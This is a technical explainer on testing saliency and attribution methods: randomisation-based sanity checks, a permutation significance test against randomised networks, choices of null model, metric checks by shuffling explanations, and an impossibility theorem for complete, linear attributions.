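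This objection is mainly a defense of methods such as gradient × input, which give black pixels no importance. It doesn't justify guided backprop's result on the X-ray, where one of the two networks was completely random and couldn't estimate age.

A better test compares two networks that should rely on different parts of the same image, as Yang and Kim's BAM benchmark does with its object and scene networks. The plain gradient did poorly on this test, although the scaling of the maps may be partly responsible. Its success on the randomisation tests may therefore overstate how well it distinguishes between two trained networks, the comparison that matters for most practical uses.

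### The order of the layers and the noise in the map

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2023) shows that uninformative maps score well if their pixel values don't covary from one network to the next. The seeded random map scores well for this reason. Ranking methods by how much their maps change therefore favours noisy methods, and the plain gradient is usually noisy.

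The second problem is that randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the procedure and still respond strongly to some features and weakly to others. Binder and colleagues show that a channel with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output after the layers above it become random. For example, if two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and the next layer weights each by an independent draw from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the first channel makes the larger contribution about 94% of the time. An accurate explanation of the partly randomised network should therefore still highlight much of what an explanation of the original network highlights.

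Binder and colleagues found that the randomisation test ranks attribution methods differently from tests of faithfulness to the network's output, and they attribute the gap to these effects. They conclude that the test is inadequate for ranking methods. The test can still rule out a method, such as guided backprop, whose map stays the same after every layer is randomised, because no lower layer then has trained weights that could explain the similarity.

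Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed them in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT averages each map over noisy copies of the input before measuring similarity, so that a method gains less from noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. This avoids having to choose a layer order or a similarity measure.

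Efficient MPRT would catch the seeded random map, which is equally complex for every network. However, it assumes that a map should be simpler for a trained network than for a randomized one. An accurate map could be complex if the trained network uses many scattered features, and a simple map could still mark the wrong place. The repairs reduce the advantage of noisy methods, but they still test only whether a map depends on the weights, which doesn't establish that the ranking is correct.

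### Turning the comparison into a significance test

All these tests need a rule for how much an explanation must change to pass. An evaluator can avoid setting an arbitrary threshold by scoring the explanation on many randomised networks and checking where the trained network's score falls among theirs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out such a test for explanations in general.

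The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals significantly predicted the emotions in the pictures. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. By analogy, an interpretability method has a dead salmon problem if it finds a convincing explanation in a network that has learned nothing.

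The test has three steps:

1. Choose a statistic T that is higher for a better explanation, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Create B randomised networks, apply the same explanation method to each, and compute T for each.
3. Calculate p = (1 + the number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If that network were another random draw, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks, so for any B, a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 randomised networks, about 0.048 for 20 and 0.0099 for 100.

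This BlockMNIST example uses invented figures. Let T be the share of the gradient's top-ranked pixels that fall in the digit's block, averaged over 1,000 test images. The trained network scores 57%. The evaluator randomises the weights 19 times and gets scores between 49% and 55%, with an average of 52%. None reaches 57%, so p = (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05. If two of the 19 had scored at least 57%, p would have been 3/20 = 0.15.

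All the scores from one randomised network share the same weights, so the 1,000 images don't count as 1,000 draws. More images make each network's score more precise, but only more randomised networks can lower the minimum p-value. To draw a conclusion about trained networks in general, the evaluator also needs more than one trained network.

DiffROAR can also serve as the statistic, though it takes a lot of computation. Randomising weights takes almost none, but scoring each set of rankings requires retraining. With one level and one run, scoring the trained network and 19 randomised ones takes 40 trainings. The full procedure of Shah and colleagues, at 110 trainings per attribution, would take 2,200.

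### Choosing a statistic that learning should change

For attribution methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using the correlation between the attribution scores and the effects of interventions, such as removing a pixel. The result can be misleading if the evaluator measures the effects separately in each network, as the test's definition implies, because a faithful method describes a random network just as well as a trained one.

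In a linear classifier, setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by exactly that pixel's gradient × input score. The correlation between the scores and the drops in output is therefore 1 for the trained classifier and for every randomised one. Since all B randomised networks have a correlation at least as high as the trained one's, p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1, the worst possible p-value, even though the explanation is perfect.

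The evaluator can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to choose a statistic that depends on the task, such as DiffROAR or the share of importance on the digit, because a random network has not learned the task. The other is to compare every map with how the trained network's output changes when pixels are removed from the image. A random network's map should then match those changes poorly, unless the image and the architecture alone are enough to predict them.

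### What different kinds of null can show

Randomising every weight is only one way to construct a null. The table lists the nulls that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes and what an evaluator could conclude if the trained network scored higher than each.

| Null | What it keeps | What a higher score would show |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Training contributed something |
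| Some layers random | Architecture, input and the other layers' learned weights | What those layers learned matters |
| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and a full training run | The link between inputs and labels matters |
| Partly trained network | Everything learned up to that point | Later training added something |
| A layer's internal values rotated at random | The information in that layer | The match between that layer and later ones matters |

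Comparisons with these nulls can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation. Suppose a network's early layers learn to detect edges from photographs, whatever their labels. Its gradient might score much higher than those of fully random networks but about the same as those of networks trained on shuffled labels. The evaluator would conclude that training affects the gradient, but would find no evidence that the gradient reflects what distinguishes one class from another.

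For gradient maps, the shuffled-label null requires training a new network for each draw, so reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 extra training runs. The other nulls need no further training if the evaluator saved partly trained versions of the network during training. None of these nulls replaces the tests from earlier sections, such as swapping maps between images, because a network can learn a pattern that is the same for every input.

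### Statistical significance and the size of an effect

In the BlockMNIST example, the trained network's gradient scores 57%, which is 5 percentage points above the random networks and 43 points below a perfect score. If it had scored 95%, p would still have been 0.05, since none of the 19 randomised networks would have reached that either. If the evaluator had tested 999 randomised networks and none had reached 57%, p would have fallen to 0.001, but the lead would still have been about 5 points.

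*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of comparison matters in experiments on probes, not input gradients. Probes are small models trained to read a property from a network's internal values. In one experiment, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the layers of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomised versions of the network.

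In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the internal values of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The model's representation of the place names before any of its main layers already gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning it accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The null kept these initial representations and randomised the layers above them, which lowered R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's final layers improved the fit only slightly, but they beat this null by about 25 standard deviations because the random versions differed so little from one another.

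Evaluators should therefore report the lead in the statistic's own units along with the p-value. They should also correct for the number of tests, which the salmon study did not do. Comparing five attribution methods at ten levels takes 50 tests, and two or three of them can be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the threshold to 0.05/50 = 0.001. A p-value that low requires at least 999 randomised networks.

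*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this kind of correction a low bar. Few people would expect a trained network to be indistinguishable from a random one, so rejecting that possibility adds little unless the trained network's lead is also large.

### Shuffling an explanation to test the metric

Randomisation can also test the metrics used to score explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. With so many to choose from, an evaluator needs to check that a metric responds to what an explanation contains. One way is to damage an explanation on purpose and see whether its score falls.

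In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested four methods that explain models of tabular data. Partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE) produce a curve for each feature, showing how the prediction depends on that feature's value. SHAP and LIME give each feature a score for each prediction, and Selbæk and Hammer averaged these scores into curves. They then added up the curves' values at new data points and measured how well the total reproduced the model's predictions.

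To test this metric, they made two damaged versions of each explanation. One shuffles the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. The other replaces the curve with random noise of similar size. The table shows R² averaged over 13 real datasets and four types of model. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

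| Method | Intact | Shuffled | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 |

The scores fell sharply for every method, so the metric does depend on the content of the explanations. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. LIME's score fell least, which Selbæk and Hammer attribute to its flatter curves. Adding up wrong curves that are nearly flat gives a prediction close to the average, and predicting the average scores about zero.

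They then gave damaged explanations to five established metrics. Infidelity compares the output changes that an explanation predicts with the actual changes when the input is perturbed at random. Faithfulness correlation makes a similar comparison when groups of features are replaced by their averages. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity and sparseness measure how concentrated the importance is. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the intact explanation scored better on each metric, where 50% is chance. The noise levels are relative to the size of each curve.

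| Metric | Noise at half the curve's size | Noise at twice the curve's size | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's metric | 93.2 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Infidelity | 75.7 | 96.2 | 34.7 |
| Sparseness | 36.8 | 36.4 | 29.1 |
| Complexity | 34.1 | 33.8 | 28.3 |

Infidelity detected heavy noise but usually rated the shuffled explanation above the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer think it responds mostly to the size of the attribution scores, which shuffling preserves. Complexity and sparseness rated damaged explanations above intact ones throughout, because noise tends to inflate the importance of a few features and make the explanation look more focused. This is also a reason for caution with Efficient MPRT, which assumes that randomising the model makes a map more complex. It is only indirect evidence,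 because Selbæk and Hammer damaged the explanations, not the models.

A metric can also do well in this experiment and still give an uninformative explanation a high score. Max-sensitivity was right about 96% of the time, but like any measure of stability it would give a perfect score to a constant map, which the experiment didn't include. Selbæk and Hammer damaged the curves from which some of the metrics, including their own, are calculated, and they acknowledge that this may favour those metrics. The metrics might rank differently under another kind of damage.

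Shuffling an explanation's scores can expose a metric that ignores the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer describe a tempting way to predict the model's output at a new point from SHAP scores. The method adds up each training example's scores, averages these totals over nearby examples and adds the model's average output. Each example's SHAP scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so the calculation just averages the model's own predictions for the nearby examples. Shuffling the scores among each example's features would not change the result, and neither would replacing them with invented scores that have the same totals.

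The same check works for image attributions. Shuffling a gradient map's values among all the pixels produces a random ranking, so DiffROAR should fall to about zero. A random ranking therefore tests the metric as well as providing a baseline for the gradient. However, shuffling single pixels also breaks up any clumps in the map, which can change a retraining score for unrelated reasons. Shuffling small blocks of pixels preserves more of the map's local structure.

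### What Bilodeau and colleagues prove about random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method satisfies intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

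A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for a reference input, or minus its average output over a reference distribution. Linearity means, roughly, that when a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, the method explains each function separately. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

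The questions are about how the model behaves near a given input, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output rather than lower it. Someone who sees only the attribution must answer yes or no. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by sensitivity (how reliably the person says yes when the answer is yes) and specificity (how reliably they say no when it is no). Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin gives rates that add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can exceed that total in the worst case over the possible models.

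An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show whether a slight increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. For example, consider two models with a single feature x, a reference value of 0 and an input of 1. The first model computes f(x) = x. The second, g, rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But a slight increase in x from the input raises f and lowers g. A rule that predicts the direction of this change from the attribution alone has to give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

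The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. In this example the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly shows the effect of a small increase in x. But for g, the gradient also suggests that lowering x would raise the output, whereas lowering x all the way to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. The complete attribution is correct for this larger change.

The theorem therefore doesn't explain why plain gradients sometimes tie with random rankings. Those comparisons rank pixels at random and test how informative they are about the label, whereas the theorem is about guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question about the model. The theorem is also a worst-case result over a class of models, so SHAP or integrated gradients may still be informative about a particular trained network.

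Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, and note that evaluating the model directly several times can then work better than many complex attribution methods. For the two models above, the output at 1.1 is 1.1 for f and 0.9 for g, and comparing each value with the model's output at 1 shows the effect of a small increase without any attribution.
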